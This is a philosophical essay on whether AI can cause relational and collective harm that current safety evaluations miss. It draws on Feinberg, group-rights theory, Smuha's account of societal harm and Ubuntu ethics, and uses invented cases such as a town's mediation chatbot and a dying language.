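# Relational and communitarian ethics as grounds for redefining AI harm

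## How AI safety counts harm now

Relational ethics treats relationships between people, and not only the separate interests of individuals, as basic to right and wrong. Communitarianism, a related view, holds that communities make people who they are and that shared goods have moral weight of their own. Writers who hold such views argue that artificial intelligence can do damage that researchers miss when they look only for injured individuals or for a catastrophe that would strike everyone. For example, a chatbot might weaken the trust between two friends, or a company might train a model on a people's stories without asking them. Whether such damage is a separate kind of harm, and whether anyone could test for it, depends on what "harm" already means in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious damage.

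### Harm as a setback to interests

The account of harm usually used comes from the philosophy of law. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg starts from what he calls the orthodox analysis, in which to harm a person is to invade, or thwart, one of that person's interests. People have an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. Welfare interests are in things almost any life plan needs, such as health and enough money. Ulterior interests are in stable, long-range aims that a person values at least partly for their own sake, such as raising a family or writing a book. A strong wish is not enough to create an interest. Most football fans badly want their team to win, but a defeat disappoints them without harming them unless they have bet on the match. Feinberg adopted this account to test it on hard cases, and did not think it self-evidently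 correct.

Welfare interests hold whether or not the person cares about them, while ulterior interests last only as long as the person wants the goal. This difference matters for AI. Suppose that someone who talks mostly to a chatbot slowly stops caring about old friends. If friendship was only an ulterior interest, it ended with the desire, and it is hard to say which interest the chatbot set back. If friendship is more like health, the harm remains. Feinberg's examples of welfare interests do not settle which kind of interest friendship is.

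Feinberg's account of harm takes relationships into account. Feinberg holds that whoever maims a child also harms the loving parent, because the parent has a lasting personal stake in the child's well-being. A passer-by who merely pities the child is not harmed. Feinberg also describes pooled interests, found in marriages and families, where people share a common lot and each comes to have a stake in how the others fare. In each case, though, the harm is to an individual, such as the child, the parent or a spouse. Aggregate harm is the total of these individual harms, and it does not include harm to the marriage or family itself. Relational writers dispute whether this total is complete or leaves out, for example, collective harm, which is damage to something a group holds together and no member could hold alone, such as a language.

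### From test item to threshold

AI researchers look for harm mainly through safety evaluations, which test whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something the testers count as dangerous or harmful. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the work of an international expert committee, defines these evaluations slightly more broadly, to include a system's "potential impacts".

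In the simplest case, the tester gives the model an item, such as a request for help with growing a dangerous virus, and a scoring rule turns the model's reply into a number. The model might earn a point for refusing in a test of behaviour, or for matching an expert's answer in a test of capability. The grader can be a short program, a person or another AI model. A fixed set of items with its scoring rule makes a benchmark, which lets researchers compare models. To interpret a score, somebody must set a threshold above which it is too high. A developer that has committed to a threshold must act when a model crosses it, by delaying the release, restricting who may use the model, or adding a guardian model, which checks another model's inputs or outputs against safety rules.

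*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) borrows a more exact vocabulary from safety engineering. An attribute is an observable property of a system, and a measure puts a number on it. A criterion is the limit that separates safe values from unsafe ones. A system outside the limit is in a hazardous state, which can lead to harm, meaning the bad experiences people have once the system is in use. For a program that approves loans, the attribute is how approvals are distributed across groups of applicants, the measure compares approval rates, and the criterion might be that the rates are equal. Unequal rates would put the program in a hazardous state, and harm would occur when the bank turns a family away.

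The last steps of this chain are the weak ones. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 computing papers. About 57% of the measures assessed the model itself, 43% assessed its output, and 25% assessed the interaction between user and output (a measure could assess more than one). The papers gave little guidance on where to set thresholds or how a score relates to harm that people experience. Four principles (fairness, transparency, privacy and trust) accounted for about 90% of the measures. Solidarity and dignity, which sound closer to relational concerns, shared the rest with five other principles, and every measure of those two assessed the user's interaction with the output.

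These figures depend on the chosen unit of analysis, meaning what a test measures, such as one reply, one user, one relationship or one community. Benchmarks mostly use the single reply. This is sensible for weapons, since one correct answer may be dangerous whoever asks for it. It works poorly for any harm that builds up between people over months, because no single reply would show it.

### Which harms trigger a safeguard

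Thresholds already change what companies do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers did not require proof that a model had hurt anyone before adding these safeguards.

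Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which developers describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports that the frameworks converge on three risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Most have no threshold for discrimination, so a model could spread stereotypes at scale, or put Black users at a disadvantage in housing and employment, without crossing any of the thresholds they do set.

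Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. The chipmaker NVIDIA includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, includes harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. Both companies extend the usual list, but discrimination sets back the interests of the people who suffer it, so Feinberg's account already covers it.

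There is a case for keeping the list short. Where consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference recommends setting thresholds in advance and testing before release. For effects that accumulate slowly, as it thinks is happening in employment and education, it recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment. This approach is reasonable if slow harms can be reversed, but some may not be, such as a community's loss of the last fluent speakers of its language.

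The list also covers more than harm to individuals. Weapons and cyberattacks threaten many separate people, so a count of casualties and losses captures most of what is bad about them. Loss of control is harder to count person by person, because people would also lose their shared say over the future, which nobody holds alone. Safety researchers therefore already worry about one thing that looks like a shared good, though at the scale of the whole species.

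### How official definitions word it

Several public bodies define AI harm more broadly than the frameworks do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which lists those who can experience harm as "individuals, groups, communities, organizations, society, the environment, and the planet". Its advice on measurement adds that the communities at risk are not always a system's direct users, so tests that cover only conversations between a model and its user can miss harm to those communities. The guide sets no threshold for harm to communities, because it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and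 to climate change, but did not mention references to communities. NIST is now revising the text.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, goes further. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads directly or indirectly to injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or "harm to property, communities or the environment". The OECD kept this wording in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which sets out a common form for reporting such events.

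It is less clear what counts as harm to a community. In a note on the phrase "groups of people", Perset and Aranda describe a community as people who live in the same place or share a characteristic or activity. By that definition, harm to a community could simply be harm to a number of people who have something in common. Other passages suggest a broader meaning. They class damage to the "social fabric" of communities as harm to the public interest, and they define an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Functioning is a property of the community as a whole, so the OECD has put something close to collective harm into an official vocabulary, but it explains little about how to recognise it.

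The European Union's AI Act defines harm more narrowly. Its definition of a "serious incident", which Perset and Aranda reprint from the text the European Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024, covers death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD drew on the Act's proposed definition for its own, which includes "groups of people" and "communities" where the Act refers only to "a person". Other parts of the Act may treat society differently. The World Internet Conference also leaves communities out of its definition of an AI incident, although the consequences it lists (physical injury, disrupted infrastructure, infringed rights, lost property) are only examples.

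*International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and its section on systemic risks has chapters on labour markets and human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report's scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, but the new one leaves such concerns to other assessments, including that of a United Nations scientific panel.

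NIST and the OECD both name communities in their definitions of harm, so it is too strong to say that official definitions ignore them. A better criticism is that these definitions have not yet produced a test for whether a community has been harmed.

### What safety researchers publish

Silva and Oduro, whose subject is racism against Black people, tried to find out which harms researchers study in practice. They draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter's idea that in modern Western thought, the white bourgeois man stands for all of humanity. They stated in advance which findings would count against their expectations about AI safety.

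One study covers the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences focus on machine learning, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. A language model sorted every paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second model then kept the papers in which safety or ethics was at least as important as any other goal, and recorded their methods, their evidence and any harm the abstract mentioned. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The annual number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers.

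| Share of papers, as Silva and Oduro coded them | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The first row is the most striking, but part of the result comes from how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. They defined ethics as research on the harms that AI causes to people and groups, so a high share of ethics papers was bound to mention such harm. They defined safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and classified papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless they treated bias mainly as a safety problem. Their coding rule for social harm also excluded catastrophic risk on its own, so an abstract about preventing an engineered pandemic could count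 as mentioning no harm to people, which is odd given the ordinary meaning of harm.

Silva and Oduro define safety more narrowly than Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who had earlier classified papers from overlapping conferences. Silva and Oduro report that only 27% of the 1,882 papers Roytburg and Miller called safety fell into their own safety class, while most of the others went to reliability or general machine learning. They say they chose the narrow definition because it governs which risks oblige companies to act. That is a good reason, but it means that the 11% figure covers frontier safety research, not everything that scholars call safety.

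Differences in topic explain some more of the gap. About 35% of the safety papers study the inner workings of models, and only 2% of those mention harm to people. The share is 26% among safety papers that evaluate harm and trustworthiness, and 46% among the thirteen on auditing. Both shares are still well below the ethics figure, so topic does not explain the whole gap, though the rule about catastrophic risk lowers these shares too.

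Silva and Oduro anticipated the objection about sorting and offered three checks that they consider independent of the sorting. The first is that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. This check is weaker than they suppose, because it counts only papers already sorted as safety. The other two are stronger. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their class, only 3 describe the racial harm in safety terms, and 55% appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers. Some of the 254 found that safety measures such as toxicity filters harm speakers of African American English, yet presented the finding as ethics. This is fairly good evidence that researchers keep racial harm and safety apart, but it does not answer the objection to comparing 11% with 78%.

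For relational ethics, the figures on method matter more. They also depend on how papers are sorted, since a study that interviews people about bias will usually count as ethics. But even among ethics papers, only about a tenth study people, and more than two thirds rely on automated metrics. Fairness and discrimination make up 42% of ethics papers, while 94 papers cover participatory and community-centred design and 42 papers cover perspectives from the Global South or decolonial thought. If the safety field took over the whole ethics agenda, it would probably still measure models and compare how they treat individuals from different groups. Silva and Oduro's coding puts harm to people and harm to social groups under one heading, so it cannot show how many papers treat a group as more than its members.

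Two of the safety papers did discuss race at some length, and one of them, from 2020, drew on Indigenous ways of knowing to argue about the control of highly general AI. Writers who want to count relational and collective harm have since drawn mainly on three bodies of thought. Ubuntu is a family of southern African ethical ideas often summarized as "a person is a person through other persons". Confucian role ethics is a reading of Confucian thought in which duties follow from lived roles such as parent, child, friend or official. Indigenous ethics covers the distinct traditions of many peoples, a number of which extend kinship and its duties to land, water and other living things. Some researchers have also begun to build safety benchmarks in African languages.

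## Whether a relationship or a community can itself be harmed

Official definitions that name communities leave open how harm to a community differs from harm to many of its members. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly in debates over the rights of nations, linguistic minorities and Indigenous peoples. Much of their disagreement is about whether a group has interests of its own that can be set back.

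### Three kinds of harm

Aggregate harm is the total of individual harms. Relational harm is damage to a tie between people, such as trust, care or the ability to make up after a quarrel. Suppose two sisters disagree about how to look after their father, and each asks a chatbot who is right. If the chatbot sides with whoever is asking and the sisters stop speaking as a result, the harm is relational. Collective harm is damage to something a whole group has in common, such as a language, a practice or self-government.

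One event can involve all of these. Each sister also loses something herself, and if enough families in a village stop settling their quarrels face to face, the village may lose the custom.

Some groups are too loose to suffer collective harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* describes how Peter French distinguishes collections of individuals, such as the people at a bus stop or everyone with a middle income, from organisations with rules and offices. Dwight Newman similarly asks whether a group stays the same group when its membership changes. A football club does, and so, on many accounts, does a nation. The OECD's description of a community covers both kinds of group, since sharing a characteristic is enough. Rejected loan applicants would qualify, but it is hard to see what they hold jointly that a bank could damage.

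A definition of relational harm needs a standard for what makes a relationship worse. Woodard, in *Metz on the Common Good and the Relational Theory*, points out that people can use their capacity for closeness to maintain a toxic relationship that makes everyone in it miserable. A chatbot that helps someone leave a violent partner helps end a relationship, but this should not count as harm. A tester who only counted a user's close relationships, or hours spent with other people, would wrongly classify it as harm.

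A relationship itself is probably never the victim of harm. Thaddeus Metz, whose relational theory draws on African philosophy, holds that people owe duties to individuals who are capable of communal relationships, not to the relationship itself. If he is right, relational harm is harm to the people in the relationship, though nobody could describe it fully by examining any one of them alone.

### Harming and wronging

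Harming someone, in Feinberg's sense, is different from wronging them, which means treating them in a way they have a claim against. *Rights, Wronging, and Equality of Status* defines a moral wrong as an interaction that makes the victim's resentment fitting and puts the wrongdoer in moral debt. This definition doesn't require a loss. For example, a stranger who naps in an empty house and leaves it spotless has wronged the owner without doing any damage. People can also be harmed without being wronged, as when a baker loses customers to a better bakery across the street.

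A group can also be wronged without being harmed. Suppose a company trains a speech model on recordings of a people's ceremonial stories without asking, and the model helps their children learn the language. The company may have advanced every interest the people have in the language, yet their council can still reasonably resent that nobody asked. A safety evaluation that found only benefits would be correct about harm, but it wouldn't settle whether the company wronged anyone.

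Whether the company wronged the people as a group or only its members depends partly on what a right is. According to the choice theory, only beings that can decide whether to hold others to their duties have rights. The political philosopher Adina Preda concludes that only groups with a procedure for making decisions can qualify. A people with a council could then have a claim against the company, while scattered speakers of a language who share no institutions could have claims only as individuals. According to the interest theory, rights protect interests, so an unorganised group could hold a right if it has interests as a group. Even then, a wrong need not be a harm. The interest explains why the duty exists, but someone can breach the duty on a particular occasion without causing damage, as the stranger in the empty house did.

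### Goods that exist only when people share them

The argument for collective harm has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some goods exist only if people share them.
2. Events can damage these goods.
3. The damage is not the sum of the members' separate losses.
4. A group can therefore suffer a harm that aggregate harm leaves out.

Many things that people call shared do not fit the opening premise. In *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, Marmor (2001) distinguishes goods that people must act together to produce, such as national security, from public goods, such as street lighting, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. People need not enjoy either kind together. Clean air is a public good, for example, but a hermit benefits from it as much as someone who lives among others. Common goods, in Marmor's sense, are ones that people can enjoy only with others, such as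 solidarity, a culture or the conviviality of a party.

The legal philosopher Denise Réaume calls a good participatory when each person's enjoyment of it depends on other people enjoying it too. Friendship and team games are standard examples. Relational and collective harm therefore both involve damage to a participatory good, whether it is shared by two people, like a friendship, or by thousands, like a language.

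The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor makes a more ambitious claim, that there are "irreducibly social goods", whose value is more than the sum of what they do for individuals. *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity* (Keba, 2010) reconstructs his argument. National defence is "decomposable", since its whole value lies in what it does for each citizen, whereas a language is more than a collection of sentences, because each sentence has meaning only within an existing system of words and rules. Taylor thinks culture relates to action as that system relates to a sentence. People could not make the choices they make without culture, so anyone who values the ability to choose must value culture too. Taylor also denies that culture is merely a tool for producing good experiences, because nobody could have the experiences of a musical tradition, for example, without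 that tradition. He writes that such cultures are worth fostering "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves" (quoted in Rothfork, *Notes, Questions & Answers & #7*).

Keba objects that culture itself depends on facts of nature. People interpret death in many ways, but they would have nothing to interpret if nobody died. If whatever makes choice possible is valuable for that reason, then so are brute facts of nature, and it is arbitrary to stop at culture. This is a good objection to Taylor's argument that culture is valuable because agency depends on it. But it doesn't affect Réaume's plainer observation that nobody can have a conversation, a friendship or a working jury alone. The argument for collective harm depends only on that observation, which holds whatever the ultimate conditions of agency are.

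The premise that common goods can be damaged is the easiest to accept. Languages lose speakers, and courts lose public trust. Nobody has to intend the damage. Marmor notes that most common goods arise from the actions of people who had no communal purpose in mind, and presumably they can decay the same way.

The premise that the damage is not a sum causes most of the difficulty, because it can mean two things. It might mean that nobody can work out the loss by studying members one at a time, since what each person loses depends on what the others do. That is true of every participatory good. Or it might mean that the total of every member's losses, including what they lose through one another, still leaves out some of the damage. The examples do not establish this second claim. Marmor makes the point with the example of a party, which is convivial, though its conviviality is good for the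 guests and not for the party itself.

Several writers do not disagree with Marmor, though readers might expect them to. According to Keba, Taylor accepts that goods are always good for people, and holds only that some are good for "us" together rather than for you and me separately. Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher whom Woodard quotes, says that the common good is no "surrogate for the sum of the different individual goods", yet defines it as a good common to individual human beings. A common good can therefore differ from a sum of private goods without being good for the group as a separate being.

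This modest reading can support collective rights as the Israeli legal philosopher Joseph Raz defines them. For Raz, a collective right exists when people's interests justify placing a duty on someone, when those interests are in a public good that people want as members of a group, and when no single member's interest would be enough to justify the duty. The Stanford entry gives the example of a city whose heavy traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's interest in safety could not justify requiring the city to build a network of walkways, but the interests of all the pedestrians together might. The pedestrians would hold that right jointly, which the philosopher Peter Jones would call "their" right rather than "its" right, and nobody would have to believe that the group exists as a separate entity.

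### The individualist reply

The philosopher Michael Hartney makes the most direct case against group value with his value-individualism, the view that "only lives of individual human beings have ultimate value". Perić explains in *Groups Have Rights* that, on this view, groups are valuable only so far as they contribute to their members' well-being. There is therefore reason to protect a group only when it does contribute, and any claim the group has is subordinate to the claims of individuals. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas adds that a thing has value only if it is valuable to someone, and that a group has no concerns apart from those of its members.

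Someone who thinks only individuals can be harmed can still value culture. Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher and defender of minority rights, values cultures largely because individuals need them to lead free lives. He therefore supports protecting a minority against the wider society but is reluctant to let it restrict its own members. An individualist of this sort can agree that some goods exist only when shared and that losing them is serious, but denies that the group suffers a further loss beyond the losses to each person.

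One answer is that groups have interests of their own. Newman argues that a club's interest in winning can require it to drop a weak player who badly wants to stay. The player shares in that interest as a member, so the member's interest derives from the club's. This is a fair description of how clubs work. But Newman also holds that the well-being of individual persons is what ultimately matters, and that a group's demands on its members are legitimate only if they serve those members. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that organisations can be agents and even persons in a limited sense, take a similar view of value. So one can consistently believe that a group can be worse off and that this matters only because of how it affects people.

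Perić suspects that no group good could count against the individualist. If any benefit counts, however indirect, then every group good will benefit some individual, and the individualist's reply becomes trivial. This objection has some force, since an individualist who defends the value of a language should be able to say roughly who would miss it and how. Perić's own counterexample is weak, however. A defensive alliance between Australia and New Zealand may benefit the United States, which is not a member, but an individualist can still count that as a benefit to individual Americans.

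Another worry is that Raz's approach favours large groups, because the number of people who share an interest affects how much weight their claim has. Some dependence on numbers seems unavoidable when a public service costs money, but the claim of a community of sixty people will then nearly always lose to a city's. An individualist can soften this by also asking how badly each person fares. *Group rights and shared interests* points out another oddity, that the approach treats both stamp collectors and nations as collections of people with a common interest. Many people feel that this misses something about nations, though it is hard to say what, other than that nations matter more to their members.

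Miodrag Jovanović rejects the individualist's starting point and defends value-collectivism, the view that a national, ethnic, linguistic or religious group can have value apart from what it contributes to its members' well-being. Jovanović presents this as the moral view implicit in laws that give peoples a right to self-determination or to their culture. But those laws do not show that the view is true, because a lawyer could also explain them as protecting joint rights of the kind Raz describes. Value-collectivism is still the clearest statement of what someone must believe to count a community's loss as a harm in itself.

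### Smuha's account of societal harm

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, applies these questions to AI and European law, and distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. These labels can be misleading because Smuha uses "collective harm" to mean the sum of the harms to a group's members, which is aggregate harm. LSE's *visualising societal harms of ai* (2023) uses the term the same way. Smuha's "societal harm" is closer to collective harm in the sense of damage to something people hold in common.

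Smuha's main example is a facial recognition system that works badly on people of colour. Each person it misidentifies suffers individual harm, and the collective harm is the sum of these cases. But the system also damages an interest shared by everyone, whatever their colour and even if it never scans them, in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha similarly argues that voter manipulation damages democracy even for people who were not manipulated, and that officials who rely on opaque software weaken the rule of law even for people who never go to court.

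Smuha's example describes an interest that individuals share, even though Smuha says the societal interest goes "over and above the sum of individual interests". That phrase suggests a good beyond the good of individuals, which individualists reject. Marmor could accept the whole example, since an equal society is good for the people who live in it. Smuha's account therefore supports looking beyond a system's direct subjects, but it does not show that society has a good of its own.

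Its practical part is more original. Smuha explains why the people affected will rarely complain. They may not know that an AI system was involved (the knowledge gap problem), the harm to each may be too small to justify a lawsuit (the threshold problem), or they may have agreed to the system in return for personal gain (the egocentrism problem). One person's consent does not protect others, because a company can use that person's data to target someone who never agreed. The harm also tends to appear late, after many repetitions, and to result from the combined acts of many organisations.

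Environmental law faced similar obstacles, and Smuha borrows from it. European law requires an assessment before projects likely to affect the environment significantly, lets the public comment, pays an agency to monitor conditions, and allows people to challenge some decisions without proving a personal injury. Smuha proposes counterparts for AI, including a published assessment before a public body buys a system. Smuha admits that measurement is the weak point. A decline in the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, although existing indices break the rule of law into more concrete parts.

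Following Feinberg's later work, Smuha counts only a *wrongful* setback to an interest as harm. This definition works for biased policing but less well for gradual damage, because the many small acts that cause such damage may each be innocent. Woodard notes that perhaps nobody has a duty to befriend a particular lonely person, though people fail collectively if no one does. Something similar might be true of a community's institutions. It is safer to establish that a loss has occurred and then ask separately whether anyone did wrong, especially when the cause is a product that people like.

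### A town and its chatbot

In an invented town of 100 people, residents usually bring their disputes to local volunteers for mediation. A company offers a chatbot that gives good private advice, and each resident who uses it gains 2 units of well-being but stops taking part in mediation. Each withdrawal makes mediation work a little less well, which lowers every resident's well-being by 0.05 units, including that of the person who withdraws.

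If *k* residents use the chatbot, each user ends at 2 − 0.05*k* and each non-user at −0.05*k*. Whatever the others do, a resident who starts using the chatbot gains 2 and loses 0.05, for a net gain of 1.95. The other 99 residents lose 4.95 in total, so each switch leaves the town as a whole 3 units worse off. When all 100 have switched, each ends at 2 − 5 = −3.

| Residents using the chatbot | Each user | Each non-user | Whole town |
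|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.95 | −0.05 | −3 |
| 40 | 0 | −2 | −120 |
| 99 | −2.95 | −4.95 | −297 |
| 100 | −3 | (none left) | −300 |

This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that everyone likes less than if they had all cooperated. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150 to build. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. But each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so they never build the station. Luminate's *The Data Delusion* applies similar reasoning to data and compares it with carbon emissions, where a neighbour's car and a distant factory affect a person more than that person's own small footprint does.

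A test of individual users would miss the town's loss. A tester who gave the chatbot to a single resident would record a gain of 1.95. One who compared users with non-users in the same town would find the users 2 units better off, however many there were. With 99 users, the worst-off person in town is the one who still refuses the chatbot, so a careless tester might conclude that it protects people. A tester would find the loss only by comparing the town with a similar one that has no chatbot.

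No resident could keep up the practice of mediation alone, so its decline is a collective harm. Yet individuals bear all of the loss. The total of −300 is therefore a correct count of aggregate harm, and Hartney would have no reason to dismiss it. The tester who missed it could have found it by looking at more than one user at a time, without adopting a different theory of value.

The result depends on the numbers. If every resident lost 0.01 from each withdrawal instead of 0.05, everyone would end at 2 − 1 = +1, even though just as many participants would have left mediation. A value-individualist would call that an improvement, but someone who thought the practice mattered in itself might not.

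### A language that nobody minds losing

A dying language shows this disagreement more clearly. Speakers of a small language might find that AI tutors, translators and assistants work much better in the national language, and switch to it over two generations. They know what they are giving up, nobody pressures them, and they and their children are content. Eventually the last speaker dies, also content. No individual is worse off, so adding up the effects on individuals would reveal no harm, even to a tester who studied the whole community for decades.

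When a language dies out in practice, an individualist can usually point to individuals who may have been harmed, even if its speakers were content to lose it. The speakers may have been content only because schools and courts gave them no real choice. Their grandchildren may want the language back. Outsiders may lose something too, and Raz allows their interest in a culture to help justify a group's right to it. And if people need their language whether or not they want it, as they need health, then the speakers' contentment does not prove that they are unharmed.

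If none of them applies, anyone who says that the switch harmed the community must claim, as Jovanović does, that a group's value does not depend on what it does for its members. Cabezas (2020), in *Does Victimless Damage Exist?*, asks the same question about morality in general. The strong feeling that something has been lost may well be correct, but it is not in itself evidence of harm to a community. A painting that burns unseen in an attic might be a loss to the world without harming anyone. The speakers also made the change themselves. If self-government is one of a community's shared goods, overruling their choice for the sake of the language would damage one such good to save another.

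It is also unclear what anyone would owe the language. Réaume's group rights are claims on outsiders, who might have to leave room for a minority language in public life or help pay for it. These rights do not oblige members to keep speaking it. Marmor thinks a duty to provide a common good would usually require people to share certain values, which a liberal society should rarely demand. *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy* proposes that minority languages spoken alongside majority ones should have standing to sue. That could help speakers whom others are pushing out, but in the imagined case no speaker would want to sue.

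### What a reform of safety testing has to assume

The town and the language call for different claims. The weaker claim is that AI can damage shared goods in ways that hurt individuals, and that tests on single users will miss this. The stronger claim is that a community's loss counts in itself, even if no person is worse off. Changing the unit of analysis does not require the stronger claim, though critics of AI safety sometimes argue as if it did.

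In *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, Lyon (2022) accepts that individuals are the only ultimate source of value but argues that an evaluation can still be about a group. Relations between social groups shape the choices open to people later, including people not yet born, whom no evaluator could identify in advance. For example, when women in some countries changed what was normal at home and at work in the twentieth century, they altered the lives of later generations in ways that nobody could have calculated person by person. Lyon concludes that an impact evaluation that measures only effects on individual members will miss important effects on a group's standing and relations.

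The weaker claim is enough to justify testing the chatbot on towns as well as on users, measuring relational harm by studying both sisters rather than only the one who uses the chatbot, and most of what Smuha proposes. Because the claim rests on losses that individualists already recognise, a developer cannot reject such tests merely by denying that communities have value of their own. The developer could still object on factual grounds that the effects are small or that testing for them would cost too much.

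The stronger claim, that a relationship or community can itself be harmed, matters mostly when somebody sets a threshold for harm. Two evaluators might both track how many children speak a language fluently, one because the language matters in itself and the other because its decline often hurts people and is hard to reverse. They would run the same test and report the same number, and would disagree only if the number fell and the speakers, with good schools available in both languages, said they did not mind.

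## Ubuntu: personhood through others and harm by AI

An individualist can accept tests of harm that look beyond single users, because losing a mediation service or a language usually hurts somebody. Writers on Ubuntu make the bolder claim that if people become persons through their relationships, damage to a relationship may be damage to the people in it, even if they feel fine and have lost nothing they wanted. This claim doesn't require a group to have interests of its own.

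On its weakest reading, the saying "a person is a person through other persons" means that children learn to speak and reason from the people around them, which nobody disputes. Philosophers have drawn much stronger moral theories from it that differ on what counts as harm and who suffers it. An invented case helps to distinguish them. Themba lives in Johannesburg and used to phone his elderly mother in their home village every evening. Now an AI agent phones her, orders her medicine and reminds her of appointments. She knows it is a machine and likes it, and her health improves. Themba has his evenings free and thinks of her less and less. On Feinberg's account of harm as a setback to interests, it is hard to identify anyone who has been harmed.

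### Personhood as an achievement

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti gave the saying its most demanding reading in a 1984 essay, "Person and Community in African Traditional Thought". Menkiti thought Western philosophers usually define a person by a feature present from the start, such as reason, will or memory. In the African tradition he described, a human being becomes a person over time by taking part in a community and meeting the obligations that come with each stage of life. Personhood therefore comes in degrees. A newborn has hardly begun to acquire it, an elder may have a great deal, and an adult can fail to achieve it.

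On this view, harm includes whatever stops people from growing as persons or sets them back, so the victim in the example is Themba, who has stopped doing what a son does. An evaluator who followed Menkiti would need to know what users still do for other people, and would learn little by asking Themba or his mother whether they were satisfied with the agent.

The danger in Menkiti's view is that if moral protection depended on how much personhood someone had achieved, infants and anyone the community had rejected would have little. Kwame Gyekye, who called Menkiti's position radical, defended a moderate communitarianism in reply. Gyekye held that people are by nature social but also able to reason and choose. A community develops these abilities but doesn't create them, so its members can question a communal practice and reject it. On Gyekye's account, when Akan speakers in Ghana say that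 a cruel man is not a person, they are judging his character, and the man still has a claim to decent treatment.

Thaddeus Metz, writing in Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), describes Gyekye's ethic as requiring people to do all they can to meet everyone's needs without violating certain individual rights. Gyekye draws no line between duty and what goes beyond it. Harm would then consist of unmet needs and violated rights. Themba's mother seems to suffer neither, unless she needs her son's company whether or not she misses it. Gyekye's ethic applies more clearly to neglect. A company that could cheaply make its medical chatbot work in a minority language, but does not bother to, has failed the people who speak it. Most safety evaluations would miss this failure because they test only for damage that a system does.

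### Harmony as identity and solidarity

Metz has tried to state the ethic as a single principle. In its current form, an act is right if and only if it respects people's capacity for harmonious relationships. Harmony combines identity and solidarity. People share an identity when they think of themselves as a "we" and cooperate, openly and by choice, on common aims. They show solidarity when they help one another out of sympathy and for the other's sake. Either can exist without the other. Someone who gives anonymously to charity shows solidarity with strangers without sharing an identity with them, and colleagues may identify with the same firm but care little about each other's welfare.

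In an earlier version of the principle, an act was right to the extent that it produced harmony. This seemed to permit wrecking one friendship to save two others. The current version avoids the problem by basing duties on a capacity that each person has, so even a hermit with no friends has full moral status.

Themba partly satisfies the principle. He arranged his mother's care for her sake, which is solidarity, but they no longer do anything together, and his sympathy is fading. He can leave the medicine orders to a machine and still respect her as someone he could share a life with. That is harder to say if he leaves all the conversation to the machine.

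The principle also covers cases outside the family. Metz contrasts identity with division, in which people think in terms of "us" and "them" and obstruct each other, and he contrasts solidarity with ill will. A social media feed that sorts neighbours into hostile camps creates division. A chatbot that manipulates someone into a sensible decision also violates the principle, even though the person ends up better off, because cooperation has to be open and chosen. Metz's theory is about wrong action, so it may show that this user was wronged without showing that they were harmed.

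Metz has also used the principle to support human rights, including rights to individual liberty. Oyowe objects that a theory cannot treat communal harmony as the most fundamental value and also value individual freedom for itself. Oyowe argues that Metz makes room for both only by changing the principle so much that it is no longer clearly communitarian. Basing everything on the capacity to relate removes the conflict between the two values, but it partly confirms Oyowe's suspicion because the individual is now the bearer of value. The individual is also the bearer of value in Immanuel Kant's ethics, which requires respect for each person's rational autonomy, but Metz replaces the capacity for reason with the capacity to relate.

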